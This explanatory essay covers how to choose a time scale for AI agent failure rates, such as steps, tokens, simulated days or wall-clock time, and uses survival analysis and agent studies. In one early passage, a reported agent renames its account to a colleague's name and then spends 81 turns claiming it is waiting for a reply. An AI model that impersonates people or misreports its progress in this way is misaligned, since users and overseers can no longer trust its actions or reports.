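# Choosing the time scale for AI agent failure rates: steps, tokens, context fill, simulated days or real elapsed time

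## Failure rates and the ways to measure how long an agent has run

A failure rate is the number of failures divided by an amount of use. Use can be measured in miles or years since purchase for a car, and in years, flight hours or landings for an aircraft. The choice matters because these measures grow at different rates. A taxi, for example, has a very different mileage from a weekend car of the same age. AI agents, programs in which a language model carries out a task through a long series of actions, raise the same problem, with more measures to choose from. In one day of operation, an agent may take thirty actions or several thousand, and a simulated business it manages may advance by an afternoon or a year.

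Here, a *run* is one continuous attempt by an agent at a task or role, from its start until the agent fails or observation ends. A *clock*, or time scale, is any quantity that only increases during a run and measures how far the run has gone.

### What happens during a run

A language model only takes in and produces text. To let it do things like open a file or send an email, a program around it supplies tools, memory and the loop in which it acts. This program is called the *scaffold*, or in some papers the harness. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The scaffold assembles a prompt from instructions, a list of available tools and the user's request. Software converts the prompt into *tokens*, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes, and the model generates new tokens in reply. If the reply requests a tool call,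 such as a command that lists the files in a folder, the scaffold runs the command, appends the output to the prompt and calls the model again. The loop ends when the model writes a message to the user instead of requesting another tool call, which can take hundreds of tool calls.

A *step* is one model call and the action it leads to. It is the most natural unit for anyone reading a log, but some studies count messages or tool calls instead.

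Tokens can be counted in two ways. *New tokens* are those that enter the run for the first time, whether the model wrote them or a tool returned them. *Processed tokens* are all the tokens the model reads or writes, including those it rereads. The two counts differ greatly in Codex, which sends the whole history to the model again at every call. If each step adds 1,000 tokens, a run of 100 steps has 100,000 new tokens but about 5 million processed tokens (1,000 plus 2,000 plus 3,000 and so on up to 100,000). Doubling the number of steps doubles the new tokens but roughly quadruples the processed tokens. Bolin acknowledges this quadratic growth in the data that Codex sends. Caching avoids much of the repeated computation but doesn't shorten the prompts.

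Every model also has a *context window*, the maximum number of tokens, input and output combined, that one call can hold. *Context fill* is the share of that window in use at a given moment. It rises as history accumulates and falls when the scaffold compacts the conversation by replacing the history with a shorter substitute. Because it can fall, context fill is not strictly a clock, though it is an obvious variable to plot failures against.

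Some tests put the agent in a simulated world with its own calendar. A *simulated day* is one day on that calendar, and it may contain a single step or dozens. In *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), the agent runs a vending machine business, and each tool moves the simulated time forward by 5 minutes, 25 minutes, 75 minutes or 5 hours. The agent can also skip to the next morning. Most runs used around 25 million tokens and took 5 to 10 real hours. Backlund and Petersson stopped each run at 2,000 messages instead of on a fixed date, so different models reached different dates. OpenAI's o3-mini got furthest, reaching day 222 with an average of at most about nine messages per simulated day. *E-Commerce Bench* (2026) lists newer simulations, including one that covers 180 days of a supermarket and two that cover a full year of business.

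*Real elapsed time*, or wall-clock time, is the time measured by an ordinary clock, including every delay from slow servers, slow tools and people who have not yet answered. *Human working time* is the time a skilled person would need for the same task. It is based on the task, while the other candidates are measured from the agent's log, so two agents that attempt the same task get the same number however many steps each takes.

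These measures can give very different lengths for the same run. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) states that "no single step count defines a long task." It describes an agent that had to ask a colleague for a file location over a company chat. The agent renamed its own account to the colleague's name, sent the question to somebody else, and then spent 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. The log shows 98 agent actions in 22 minutes, but only two changes to anything outside the agent. The run was fairly long in steps but short in minutes, and the damage came from those two changes.

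### Survival probability, hazard rate and cumulative hazard

*Assessing Product Reliability*, a handbook from the US standards institute NIST, defines three linked quantities that reliability engineers use to describe failure. For an agent, the *survival probability* is the chance that a run has not yet failed at a given point. The *hazard rate* is the rate of failure per unit of the chosen time scale, among runs that have not yet failed. NIST compares it to a speedometer reading, which holds for one instant and may differ in the next. The *cumulative hazard* is the hazard rate added up from the start of the run, and the survival probability equals e^(−cumulative hazard).

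Take 100 runs of an invented agent, with a count of failures every 100 steps.

| Steps | Runs still going at the start | Failures | Survival probability at the end | Average hazard rate per step | Cumulative hazard at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–100 | 100 | 10 | 0.90 | 0.00105 | 0.105 |
| 100–200 | 90 | 9 | 0.81 | 0.00105 | 0.211 |
| 200–300 | 81 | 16 | 0.65 | 0.00220 | 0.431 |

Failures dropped from 10 to 9 between the first block and the second, but the hazard rate stayed the same because fewer runs were left to fail. The hazard rate doubled in the third block. The last column shows the cumulative hazard, which is the running total of hazard rate times steps. Raising e to the power of minus 0.431 gives the surviving fraction, 0.65. The cumulative hazard is not a probability, so it can exceed one. When it equals one, about 37% of runs survive.

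When time is counted in whole steps, a researcher can also define the hazard for each step. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) defines the hazard at step t as the probability that the event happens at t, given that it had not happened by step t − 1. The event is the agent's first "claim", which ends the episode, and observation stops at step 20. A run that reaches step 20 without a claim is *censored*. Its eventual end is unknown, but it still counts as evidence of surviving 20 steps.

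Hazard rates apply only to first failures. NIST reserves the term for units that leave the population when they fail, and uses a different measure, the rate of occurrence of failures, for machines that are repaired and returned to service. For agents, the simplest convention is to treat a restart as a new run with every clock at zero. This is safe if nothing carries over from the earlier run. An agent that restarts with its old notes and half-finished orders may be more or less likely to fail than a fresh one.

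### Changing from one clock to another

Suppose the hazard is known per step and somebody wants it per day. Let x be real time and u(x) the number of steps taken by time x. At any given moment the run has accumulated a certain cumulative hazard, and that amount is the same whether the moment goes by the name "day 7" or "step 2,100". Differentiating with respect to x (the chain rule) gives the conversion:

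hazard per unit of x = hazard per unit of u × u′(x)

Here u′(x) is the *usage rate*, the number of steps the agent takes per unit of real time. The same relation appears in more general form in *Multiple Time Scales in Survival Analysis* (Duchesne, 1999), a statistics thesis about machines and patients whose age can reasonably be measured in more than one way. One of its examples is a car that accumulates mileage at a constant rate, which varies by owner.

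An agent with a constant hazard of 0.0005 per step fails on average once per 2,000 steps. In a busy deployment it takes 300 steps a day, so its hazard per day is 0.0005 × 300 = 0.15, or one failure in about 6.7 days. In a quiet deployment the same agent takes 30 steps a day, so its hazard per day is 0.015, or one failure in about 67 days. After a week, the busy run has taken 2,100 steps and has a 35% chance of not having failed, while the quiet run has taken 210 steps and has a 90% chance.

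Converting between days and steps doesn't change a run's survival probability at a given moment. The busy run has a 35% chance of surviving to the end of day 7 on either clock. The choice of clock changes which moment of the quiet run we compare it with. At the end of day 7, the quiet run's chance of survival is 90%, so the two runs differ greatly when matched by days. They don't differ when matched by steps, because the quiet run also has a 35% chance of surviving to step 2,100, which it reaches on day 70.

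The ranking of two agents can depend on whether the failure rate is per step or per day. Suppose a second agent fails once per 1,000 steps and takes 30 steps a day, while the first takes 300. The second agent is twice as likely to fail at each step, but its daily hazard is 0.03 against the first agent's 0.15, so it looks five times safer per day. Both figures are correct, but a report that gives only one and omits the workload will mislead some readers.

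This arithmetic assumes that the hazard per step is the same at 300 steps a day as at 30. Duchesne calls a time scale "ideal" if age on that scale determines the survival probability regardless of usage, and nothing guarantees that steps have this property. Duchesne also assumes that usage is external, meaning that whatever sets the pace of use is independent of the time of failure. This is mostly true of a car's mileage but may not be true of an agent's steps because, as Wang and colleagues point out, repeated failures can turn a twenty-operation task into eighty operations. A high step count is then partly a result of the agent already having trouble, and dividing failures by steps makes a struggling agent look more reliable than it is.

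### Rising and falling hazards

Whether an agent seems to get more or less dependable during a run also depends on the time scale. If the agent with a constant hazard of 0.0005 per step takes 300 steps a day for two days and 30 a day after that, its hazard per day drops from 0.15 to 0.015 on the third day. Someone who reads the log in days could conclude that runs become more dependable once they survive the first two days, even though the hazard per step hasn't changed.

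The Weibull curve is the standard family for hazards that rise or fall. The probability of surviving to time t is e^(−(t/s)^k), where s sets the scale and k is the *shape*. Random's *The Weibull Distribution*, a page of an online probability text, shows that the hazard is proportional to t^(k−1), so it falls when k is below 1, stays constant when k equals 1 and rises when k is above 1. It also shows that every Weibull time is a transformed constant-hazard time. So if the hazard is constant on clock u, and u is proportional to t^k, the failures follow a Weibull curve with shape k on clock t.

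An agent with a constant hazard of 0.0005 per step can have a rising or falling hazard per day, depending on how its pace changes. If it picks up more work as it goes and its step count grows as 100 × t², with t in days, it has taken 100 steps after one day and 900 after three. Its hazard is then 0.1 per day at the end of day 1 and 0.3 per day at the end of day 3, a Weibull curve with k = 2. If it instead slows down and its step count grows as 600 × √t, its hazard is 0.15 per day at the end of day 1 and 0.05 per day at the end of day 9, a Weibull curve with k = ½.

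Real scaffolds produce curves like these as a side effect. If a scaffold sends the full history to the model at every call, processed tokens grow roughly as the square of steps. A hazard that is constant per step then falls per processed token (k = ½), and a hazard that is constant per processed token rises per step (k = 2). In most of their experiments, Backlund and Petersson instead gave the model only the last 30,000 tokens of history. Once a run outgrows that limit, each call reads about the same amount, so processed tokens grow at a roughly constant rate per step. Their models also used markedly fewer tools per simulated day after about day 120, so a constant hazard per step would look like a falling hazard per simulated day.

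A usage rate that stays constant through the run changes the level of the hazard but not its shape. NIST gives an example of fuel pumps whose failures follow a Weibull distribution with k = 1.5 and a scale of 8,000 hours of use. A typical pump runs 800 hours a year, so about 30% of pumps fail within five years, or 4,000 hours of use. At 400 hours a year, the same formula gives about 12%. Both groups still have k = 1.5 when time is measured in years, so their failure rate still rises with age.

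Any published claim about the hazard of AI agents therefore needs to include the time scale used. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a roughly constant hazard per minute of human working time. Ord has since concluded that the hazard declines, but Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, argues that the underlying success curves cannot establish this. Neither a constant nor a declining hazard on this scale would carry over to steps or days without a conversion.

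### Comparing agents and forecasting operation

People who keep logs of agent failures usually want either to choose between two models or scaffolds, or to predict whether an agent will get through the next month in a real job. To choose, they need a time scale on which a difference in failure rates reflects the agents and not the pace at which each happened to work, and it doesn't have to be linked to the calendar. To predict, they need that link and more than a hazard rate, because, as Duchesne observes, prediction generally requires knowledge of how usage will be distributed. At one failure per 2,000 steps, the example agent has a 64% chance of getting through thirty days if it takes 30 steps a day, and about a 1% chance if it takes 300.

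## What a time scale must do to be useful

An aircraft's metal corrodes even when it is parked, its engines wear while they run, and its landing gear takes a jolt at every touchdown. Age, flight hours and landings are therefore all reasonable measures of how much of its life an aircraft has used up. The three measures diverge because a short-haul aircraft may land eight times a day and a long-haul one once. *Alternative time scales and failure time models* (Duchesne and Lawless, 2000) uses this example to introduce the question of what makes a time scale good.

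### Lifetimes that vary as little as possible

Farewell and Cox (1979), in *A Note on Multiple Time Scales in Life Testing*, looked for a single time scale that would give a simple explanation of failures recorded on several scales. They wanted one that "accounts for as much of the variation as possible, in some sense" (quoted in Duchesne). In their example, the onset of breast cancer, they combined a woman's age with the time since the birth of her first child. They gave a way to check whether a proposed scale explains the failures, but did not define a good scale exactly or give a general method of finding one.

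Kordonsky and Gertsbakh (1997) studied equipment such as aircraft modules, whose lifetimes can be measured in flight hours or number of flights. Their earlier paper, *Choice of the best time scale for system reliability analysis* (1993), defines the best scale as the one on which lifetimes have the smallest *coefficient of variation*, which is their standard deviation divided by their mean. In their test and field data, a weighted sum of several usage measures had a considerably lower coefficient than the separate measures.

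Here are four invented aircraft parts, two from short-haul and two from long-haul aircraft.

| Part | Flights at failure | Hours per flight | Flight hours at failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (short-haul) | 9,000 | 1.5 | 13,500 |
| B (short-haul) | 11,000 | 1.5 | 16,500 |
| C (long-haul) | 9,000 | 8 | 72,000 |
| D (long-haul) | 11,000 | 8 | 88,000 |

The coefficient of variation is 0.10 in flights and 0.69 in flight hours. An engineer can therefore tell whether a part is nearly new or overdue for replacement if they know it has made 8,000 flights, but not if they know only that it has flown 20,000 hours.

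Duchesne objects that low variation is not obviously connected to whether a scale is the right one. Taking the square root of every flight count loses no information and keeps the parts in the same order, yet it halves the coefficient of variation from 0.10 to 0.05. Squaring the counts doubles it to 0.20. Similarly, if an agent's processed tokens grow as the square of its steps and its hazard per step is constant, the coefficient of variation of its lifetimes is 1 in steps and about 2.2 in processed tokens. Someone choosing by variation alone would pick steps, even though either count can be calculated from the other.

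Duchesne proves that choosing the scale with the lowest coefficient of variation works in a restricted setting. Suppose each unit is used at its own constant rate and every candidate scale is a weighted sum of the same two measures, such as hours plus some multiple of landings. If units of equal age on one of these scales always have an equal chance of survival, that scale has the lowest coefficient of variation. On any other weighting, heavily and lightly used units have different average lifetimes, which adds to the spread. The criterion is therefore sensible for setting the weights in a combined scale, but it is a poor way to choose between a scale and its square.

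### Equal age, equal chance of survival

If a taxi and a weekend car have the same age on a good scale, they should have had the same chance of getting that far without a failure. Kordonsky and Gertsbakh called a scale with this property load-invariant. Duchesne and Rosenthal (2003), in *On the Collapsibility of Lifetime Regression Models*, list "virtual age" and "intrinsic scale" as other names for it. Duchesne, who calls such a scale *ideal*, defines it formally:

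Pr(X ≥ x | usage history) = G(t)

X is the real time at which the unit fails, t is the unit's age on the scale at real time x, and G is the same decreasing curve for every usage history. Units with the same t therefore have the same probability of having survived, even if their usage histories differ.

Failure times on an ideal scale are therefore statistically independent of usage history. Steps are an ideal scale for the earlier agent, which has a constant hazard of 0.0005 per step. Its busy runs (300 steps a day) are more likely to have failed than its quiet runs (30 steps a day) after the same number of days, but equally likely after the same number of steps.

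Engineers value an ideal scale because it lets an airline write one maintenance schedule for its whole fleet, however hard each aircraft works, and lets a laboratory shorten its tests. In Duchesne's example, a component's failures depend mainly on accumulated voltage-time, so a short test at very high voltage can stand in for a long period of normal use. If an agent's failures depended on steps alone, running 2,100 steps in an afternoon would be as informative as a week of work at 300 steps a day.

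An ideal scale always exists, at least when usage doesn't respond to the unit's condition, and the proof takes two lines:

1. Pr(X ≥ x | usage history) = e^(−H), where H is the cumulative hazard that this history has produced by time x.
2. H never decreases, so it can serve as a time scale, and the survival probability at age t = H is e^(−t) whatever the history.

This result is of little use by itself, because nobody can read H from a log. Finding a run's age on this scale requires knowing how much hazard each part of its history produced, which is what the logs were needed to find out. The proof guarantees that the scale exists, but using it in practice requires expressing H in quantities that people can measure.

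Suppose the same agent also has a hazard of 0.01 per day, because logins expire and its notes go out of date even while it does nothing. Its cumulative hazard is then 0.0005 × steps + 0.01 × days. Steps are no longer an ideal scale, because the chance of surviving to step 2,100 is 33% for the busy run, which gets there on day 7, and 17% for the quiet run, which gets there on day 70. Dividing the cumulative hazard by 0.0005 gives an ideal scale in units of steps, steps + 20 × days. Both runs have a 33% chance of surviving to age 2,240 on this scale, which the busy run reaches after 7 days and the quiet run after about 45 days.

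Dividing by 0.0005 did no harm because any one-to-one transformation of an ideal scale is also ideal. The hazard on an ideal scale can therefore rise, fall or stay constant, so a constant hazard is convenient but isn't evidence that the scale is ideal.

### Current readings instead of whole histories

The clock in the last example depends only on the current step count and the current day, not on whether the agent took its steps early or late. Survival is *collapsible* when, as here, it depends on the usage history only through the current readings of the usage measures. Oakes introduced the idea in 1995 and returned to it in *On Multiple Time Scales and Collapsibility* (2026), which also discusses an "exchange rate" between measures of time. In the example, the exchange rate is 20 steps to the day.

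Duchesne illustrates such an exchange rate with an invented rule for smokers, in which each pack of cigarettes ages a person by one day. Someone aged 50 who has smoked 3,650 packs is then "as old" as a non-smoker of 60. Oakes also discusses smoking and life expectancy, and considers such messages compelling but oversimplified, partly because it is hard to say what would have happened to the same person had they behaved differently. An exchange rate for agents needs the same caution. If it comes from comparing busy deployments with quiet ones, it may partly reflect other differences between them, so slowing down a busy agent may not bring the predicted benefit.

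Another option is to multiply the two measures. In a model of car reliability, Duchesne uses the scale age^0.1 × mileage^0.9. This scale depends mostly on mileage, since doubling a car's mileage at a fixed age multiplies its value on the scale by 1.87, while doubling its age at a fixed mileage multiplies it by only 1.07. Duchesne's *On a Class of Simple Lifetime Regression Models, Multiple Time Scales* reports that collapsible models fit several types of data quite well and cites Oakes's work on miners exposed to asbestos dust.

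Collapsibility is still a strong assumption. Duchesne and Rosenthal point out that it requires the damage from time and use to be cumulative and permanent, which is reasonable for brake pads but doubtful for agents. If a long, cluttered history makes an agent error-prone and compaction clears the clutter, two runs at the same day and step can have had quite different hazards up to that point, depending on when the scaffold compacted each of them.

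Duchesne and Rosenthal also consider failures that are sudden accidents, with a hazard at any moment that depends only on the time and the current rate of use. They show that such a model is collapsible only if the hazard is a linear function of that rate, so doubling the rate must double the part of the hazard that comes from use.

Two runs can match in both elapsed days and total steps but have different survival probabilities. Suppose an agent's hazard per day grows with the square of its pace, from 0.15 at 300 steps a day to 0.60 at 600, perhaps because many operations at once interfere with one another. One run takes 300 steps a day for ten days. Another takes 600 a day for five days and then rests for five. Both reach 3,000 steps by day 10, but their cumulative hazards are 1.5 and 3.0, so their survival probabilities are 22% and 5%. Any time scale calculated only from elapsed days and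 total steps would give both runs the same value. Distinguishing them requires another measure that differs between the runs, such as a running total of steps taken while other operations were in progress.

This problem can be easy to miss in logs. If every run keeps its own steady pace, no two runs reach the same day and step by different routes, and Duchesne notes that any model is then trivially collapsible. Researchers need runs whose pace changes to detect a violation of collapsibility.

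### When the failure changes the usage

All of this assumes that usage is *external*, or independent of the time of failure. In Duchesne and Rosenthal's version of the assumption, past usage may help to predict future usage, but knowing how worn the unit is does not improve the prediction. An *internal* measure, such as the amount of wear on a part, reflects the condition of the unit. Duchesne mostly sets internal measures aside, because conditioning on their full history brings in information about the future failure. For example, if a run's step count stops permanently at 4,200, its full history shows when the run ended, so it makes no sense to ask for its chance of survival given that history.

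Agents often break the assumption because they set their own pace. A failing agent may repeat a tool call hundreds of times, use up tokens on pages of reasoning, or repeatedly report that it is waiting, like the agent Wang and colleagues describe. In a simulation, it may stop calling the tool that advances the date.

Looping can hide a large difference in how often two agents get into trouble. Suppose agent A gets into trouble once per 1,000 steps on average, then loops for another 1,000 steps before the log records a failure. Agent B gets into trouble once per 2,000 steps on average and stops at once. Both logs contain one failure per 2,000 steps, although A gets into trouble twice as often per step of sound work. A's log also can't contain a failure before step 1,000, so its measured hazard is zero until then and 0.001 per step afterwards. A therefore appears to wear out, even though it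 gets into trouble at a constant rate.

Idle time distorts lifetimes measured in real time. If an agent stops acting on day 3 and its owner declares it failed on day 8, its recorded lifetime is correct in steps but five days too long in real time.

The researcher may also get cause and effect backwards. Suppose healthy runs take 300 steps a day and failing runs loop through 3,000 on their last day. A run that fails on day 5 has then taken 4,200 steps, or 840 a day, while the runs that survive average 300. All the runs with a high average pace failed, but their pace was high because they were already failing. A researcher who tried to prevent failures by limiting the agent to 300 steps a day would only make the loop last longer.

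If someone can tell when the trouble started, the simplest remedy is to end the run there. Another is to use a count determined by outside events, such as customer requests received, which a looping agent can't inflate. The agent can still affect that count, since customers may leave a badly run shop. Duchesne sketches a more general approach, which models the failure time and the internal measures jointly, but leaves its development to further research.

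### A checklist for agents

These arguments give five requirements for an agent's clock.

1. It never decreases during a run. Context fill therefore doesn't qualify, but a running total based on it, such as the number of steps taken with the window more than 80% full, would.
2. People can read it in both the test and the deployment. Airlines can use landings because they log every one. Simulated days have no counterpart in a real office, and a company that buys an agent as a finished service may never see its token counts.
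3. The failure doesn't drive it. Real elapsed time is the safest choice here, provided that the log dates the failure correctly, since nothing an agent does can speed it up or slow it down. Steps and tokens qualify only to the extent that the workload determines how many there are.
4. One unit means the same thing for every model and scaffold in the comparison. If one scaffold logs ten simultaneous tool calls as a single step and another logs them as ten, their failure rates per step aren't comparable.
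5. It tracks the cause of failure. *Statistical analysis of time-to-event data with multiple time scales* (2026), a Leiden dissertation, describes time scales as proxies for the mechanisms behind an event. For a cancer patient, time since diagnosis, time since treatment and age each represent a different pathway to death. For an agent, expired logins point to real time, a small risk of a destructive command at each action points to steps, and confusion from an overlong history points to tokens.

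The third and fifth requirements are hard to meet together. The quantities closest to the cause of failure are often the ones that a failing agent changes most, while real elapsed time doesn't depend on the agent's behaviour but may have little to do with why it fails. I would give the third requirement priority when comparing models, because a time scale that advances faster for a struggling agent makes its failure rate look lower. A time scale only loosely related to the cause of failure mainly adds noise, as long as the agents work at a similar pace.

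An agent can usually fail in more than one way, and a single time scale may not suit every kind of failure. Duchesne and Rosenthal examine a unit that can fail either because its wear passes a limit or because of an accident that becomes more likely as wear builds up. When wear is partly random, no formula in time and total use describes survival unless use has no effect on wear. Recording the kind of each failure is therefore worthwhile, because expired logins and destructive commands can then have separate time scales.

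The fourth requirement takes more than consistent counting conventions. Duchesne defines an ideal scale for a population of similar devices, and two models may not be similar enough to share one. Suppose agent A has a hazard of 0.0005 per step plus 0.01 per day, and agent B has 0.00025 per step plus 0.05 per day. One day then adds as much cumulative hazard as 20 steps for A and 200 steps for B. B has the lower daily hazard at 300 steps a day (0.125 against 0.160), but A has the lower one at 30 steps a day (0.025 against about 0.058). Which agent is more reliable depends on the workload, so no choice of time scale can settle the question in general.

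### Comparison and forecasting

The best time scale for a comparison may not be the best for a forecast, because a comparison should remove the effect of pace and a forecast has to include it.

A company might run many copies of the agent with a constant hazard of 0.0005 per step, half of them at 300 steps a day and half at 30. Given the thirty-day survival chances already stated, 1% for busy copies and 64% for quiet ones, about 32% of the fleet survives the month. The company can estimate this figure from past deployments by recording only how many days each copy lasted. If next month's fleet has the same mix of work, real time is the better time scale because the company doesn't have to forecast steps.

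The same 32% would be a bad basis for comparing this agent with a competitor that has worked only in quiet offices. The company also couldn't rely on it if the mix of busy and quiet deployments changed. With 90% of copies in busy deployments, only about 7% of the fleet would survive the month, even though the agent's reliability per step would be unchanged.

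## Counting steps and tokens

Almost every agent log contains step and token counts, so steps and tokens are the easiest units for a failure rate. Both counts depend on the scaffold as well as on how much work the agent has done, because the scaffold determines how much work goes into one step and how much history the model rereads at each call.

### What counts as a step

Suppose an agent has to read ten files and save a summary. One scaffold allows a single tool call per reply. Another lets the model request all ten files at once. A third lets the model hand the reading to a *sub-agent*, a second agent with its own history, which reads the files one by one and reports back. The table counts model replies and tool results as messages and leaves out the closing message to the user.

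| Scaffold | Model calls | Tool calls | Messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| One tool call per reply | 11 | 11 | 22 |
| Parallel tool calls | 2 | 11 | 13 |
| Sub-agent, main log only | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Sub-agent, both logs | 13 | 12 | 25 |

If one attempt in ten fails under every scaffold, a hundred attempts produce ten failures. Those hundred attempts take 1,100 model calls when the agent makes one tool call at a time and 200 when it makes them in parallel. The failure rate per model call is therefore 5.5 times higher with parallel calls, although the agent reads the same files and fails in the same share of attempts. Tool calls are a steadier count in this example, but a count from the main agent's log alone leaves out most of the work.

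Published studies also define a step differently. *Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines it as one turn of the agent, with one piece of reasoning and one action. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) also includes the environment's response. In *TRAJDEBUG* (2026), a step contains reasoning, an action or a response, so one turn may contain several steps. The log of the agent that renamed its own account, described by Wang and colleagues, has 201 events but only 98 agent actions.

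*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses a much smaller step, which consists of looking up one number and adding it to a running total. GPT-5 managed 2,176 of these steps in a single exchange with at least 80% accuracy, and Claude Sonnet 4 managed 432. In a log of model calls, each of these exchanges would be one step.

### The baseline of equal, independent steps

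The simplest model of a long task has N steps, each correct with probability p regardless of what came before, and a single error ruins the task. The chance of success is then p^N. At p = 0.99 it falls below one half at 69 steps. Sinha and colleagues rearrange the formula to give the number of steps that an agent can complete with probability s:

N = ln(s) / ln(p)

If an agent must have a 50% chance of finishing a task (s = 0.5), raising its success rate per step, p, from 0.99 to 0.999 increases the number of steps the task can have from 69 to 693. This calculation assumes a constant hazard of 1 − p per step. Wang and colleagues also give a general form in which the hazard λ_t can differ at every step, and the chance of surviving N steps is the product of (1 − λ_t) over those steps.

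Real agents often recover from errors, but the baseline assumes they never do. Zhao and colleagues found at least one corrected error in 71% of successful coding runs. Rahman and colleagues found that agents still solved the task in 30.5% of runs that contained a mistake. Recovery was much more common in software engineering, where failing tests exposed errors the agent had overlooked, than in general computer use. A p^N calculation based on the share of correct steps therefore underestimates the success rate where mistakes are easy to repair.

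Errors also cluster. Rahman and colleagues studied 2,518 runs, 2,416 of which had every step labeled correct or incorrect. In software engineering, a step was wrong 3.0% of the time after a correct step and 40.4% of the time after a wrong one. In computer use, the figures were 5.3% and 58.1%.

An average error rate mixes these two situations. An agent that follows the software-engineering percentages makes an error in about 4.8% of its steps in the long run. With that average, the p^N formula gives 0.952^28, or a 25% chance of completing 28 steps, the mean length of a software run, without an error. The correct figure is 0.97^28, or 43%, because only the 3.0% rate applies before the first error.

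Wang and colleagues illustrate the effect of recovery with an invented agent. At each step, a clean run has a 3% chance of picking up an error, and a run with an error has a 5% chance of failing for good. Without recovery, about 10% of runs survive 100 steps. If a run with an error also has a 25% chance per step of becoming clean again, about 60% survive.

The hazard in this model rises even though the probabilities stay constant. A clean run can't fail permanently at its first step, and has a 0.15% chance of doing so at its second. The hazard then climbs towards 3% per step without recovery, or about 0.5% with recovery. A rising hazard per step therefore doesn't prove that later steps are harder.

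### Studies that measure the hazard at each step

*Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* gives the agent the same choice at every step, so it comes close to a laboratory test of equal steps. The agent can claim one marshmallow immediately, which ends the run, or wait and receive two after step 20. Agents claimed early in 17.6% of 84,540 runs with eight models. The hazard was 6.2% at the first step and averaged about 0.7% over the other 19.

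The pooled figures hide differences between models. GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku had a nearly flat hazard, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had an early spike, and Llama 3.1 8B had an early and a late peak. The analysis could show these shapes because it estimated a separate baseline for each step instead of assuming a curve. Prompting the agent to act as a child rather than an adult multiplied the odds of claiming by 8.65.

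These results are weak evidence about agents at work. The models are small or old, and they are allowed to claim the marshmallow, so doing so isn't a mistake. The instructions also call the 20 steps "minutes", so the experiment can't separate the effect of steps from that of simulated time.

In *Time-To-Inconsistency*, Li, Krishnan and Padman (2025) measured survival in conversation turns. They asked nine models 700 academic questions, kept the conversations that began with a correct answer, and then tried up to eight times to talk the model out of its answer. The first wrong answer counted as the failure. The data contain 36,951 turns.

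Li and colleagues compared three kinds of statistical model. Each factor multiplies the hazard in a Cox model, while in an accelerated failure time model it stretches or compresses the time scale. A random survival forest uses many decision trees to group the conversations and averages the results, without assuming a particular formula. The Weibull accelerated failure time model had an error score of 0.180, much better than the basic Cox model's 0.344 and slightly better than the forest's 0.190. An abrupt change in wording or subject from one prompt to the next sharply raised the hazard, so turns with different content weren't equally risky.

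The total amount of such change over a conversation appeared to protect the model. This finding should be treated with caution because the total can only grow as the conversation continues. The accelerated models used summaries of each conversation, which may partly record how long it lasted. Duchesne describes this problem with internal measures. It may also have made the accelerated models look more accurate than they would be in live use.

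Sinha and colleagues tested whether accuracy stays constant when every turn requires the same simple operation. They gave models a dictionary that matched five-letter words to whole numbers. At each turn, the model received one word and added its number to a running total. All but the smallest models were almost perfect at the first turn, but even for the best of them, Qwen3-32B, the chance of an error-free run fell below 50% within 15 turns. Under the baseline of a constant 99% accuracy per turn, that chance would not fall below 50% until turn 69.

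To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with a history containing a chosen share of errors. With an error-free history, the smaller models were still less accurate at turn 100 than at turn 1, while models with more than 200 billion parameters stayed close to perfect. Adding errors to the history made the large models less accurate too, an effect they call *self-conditioning*. Qwen3 models that wrote out their reasoning before each answer did not show this effect.

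Whether self-conditioning affects a hazard rate depends on which event counts as the failure. It can't affect the hazard of a first error, because the history contains no errors until then. If small errors are allowed and only a decisive one counts, two runs with the same number of steps and tokens can face different risks because one has more mistakes in its history. In that case, neither steps nor tokens would be an ideal time scale.

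*Beyond pass@1* (2026) compared success on tasks of different lengths, using 23,392 attempts by ten models. Mean success was 76.3% on short tasks, 59.8% on medium, 50.5% on long and 52.1% on very long ones. For most models, the drop from short to medium was larger than a constant risk per step predicts. *Beyond pass@1* attributes this to errors that lead to further errors. Clustering of errors alone can't explain the extra drop, because it makes error-free runs more common at a given average error rate, as the 43% and 25% above show. The further errors would have to lower success by preventing recovery. The slight rise from long to very long tasks also doesn't fit a hazard that keeps increasing, although the tasks in the four groups may differ in more than length.

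Mixing tasks of unequal difficulty can also make the hazard seem to fall, as Zhao points out for curves of success against human working time. Suppose half of an agent's tasks have a hazard of 0.002 per step and half have 0.02. The average hazard falls from 0.011 at the start to about 0.0045 after 100 steps, because most runs on the hard tasks have failed by then. The hazard within each task hasn't changed. Repeated runs of the same task can separate this effect from a real decline.

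### Where errors enter a run

Zhao and colleagues annotated 1,184 failed runs by coding agents, covering seven models and three scaffolds. The median failed run had 27 steps, but the median decisive error came at step 7. Half of the runs were past recovery by about step 12, and the first visible sign of trouble typically appeared around step 16.

In one run, an agent tried to enter a software repository at step 2. The command failed without an error message, and the agent started building a website in the wrong folder. By step 6 it was committed to that folder. The problem did not appear in the log until step 23, when a command reported that the folder was not a repository.

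The choice of failure date therefore strongly affects the failure rate. A typical failure comes after almost four times as many steps when it is dated to the end of the run instead of the decisive error. The extra steps reveal little about how long the agent worked soundly, since 82% of the failed runs continued without real progress after they were past recovery. Agents that kept repairing the wrong problem took a median of 21 further steps.

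These early errors don't show that the first steps are riskier. Decisive errors came at step 12 on average. If the chance of such an error were the same at every step, the median would be about 8, close to the observed 7. Estimating that chance properly would also require the steps from the 610 successful runs, which these figures leave out.

Other studies give the position of the error as a fraction of the run. Wang and colleagues put the median origin of the error at 0.18 in failed runs by teams of agents. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) puts the median decisive step at 0.28. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) reports that first errors are concentrated early in the run and that accuracy per step doesn't recover afterwards. However, *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) finds that first errors in failed research runs are most common near the beginning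 and the end.

An error's position as a fraction of the run can't serve as a time scale, because nobody knows the run's length until it ends. The fraction also depends on how long the agent continues after the error. An error at step 7 is at 0.26 of a 27-step run but at 0.07 of a 100-step run.

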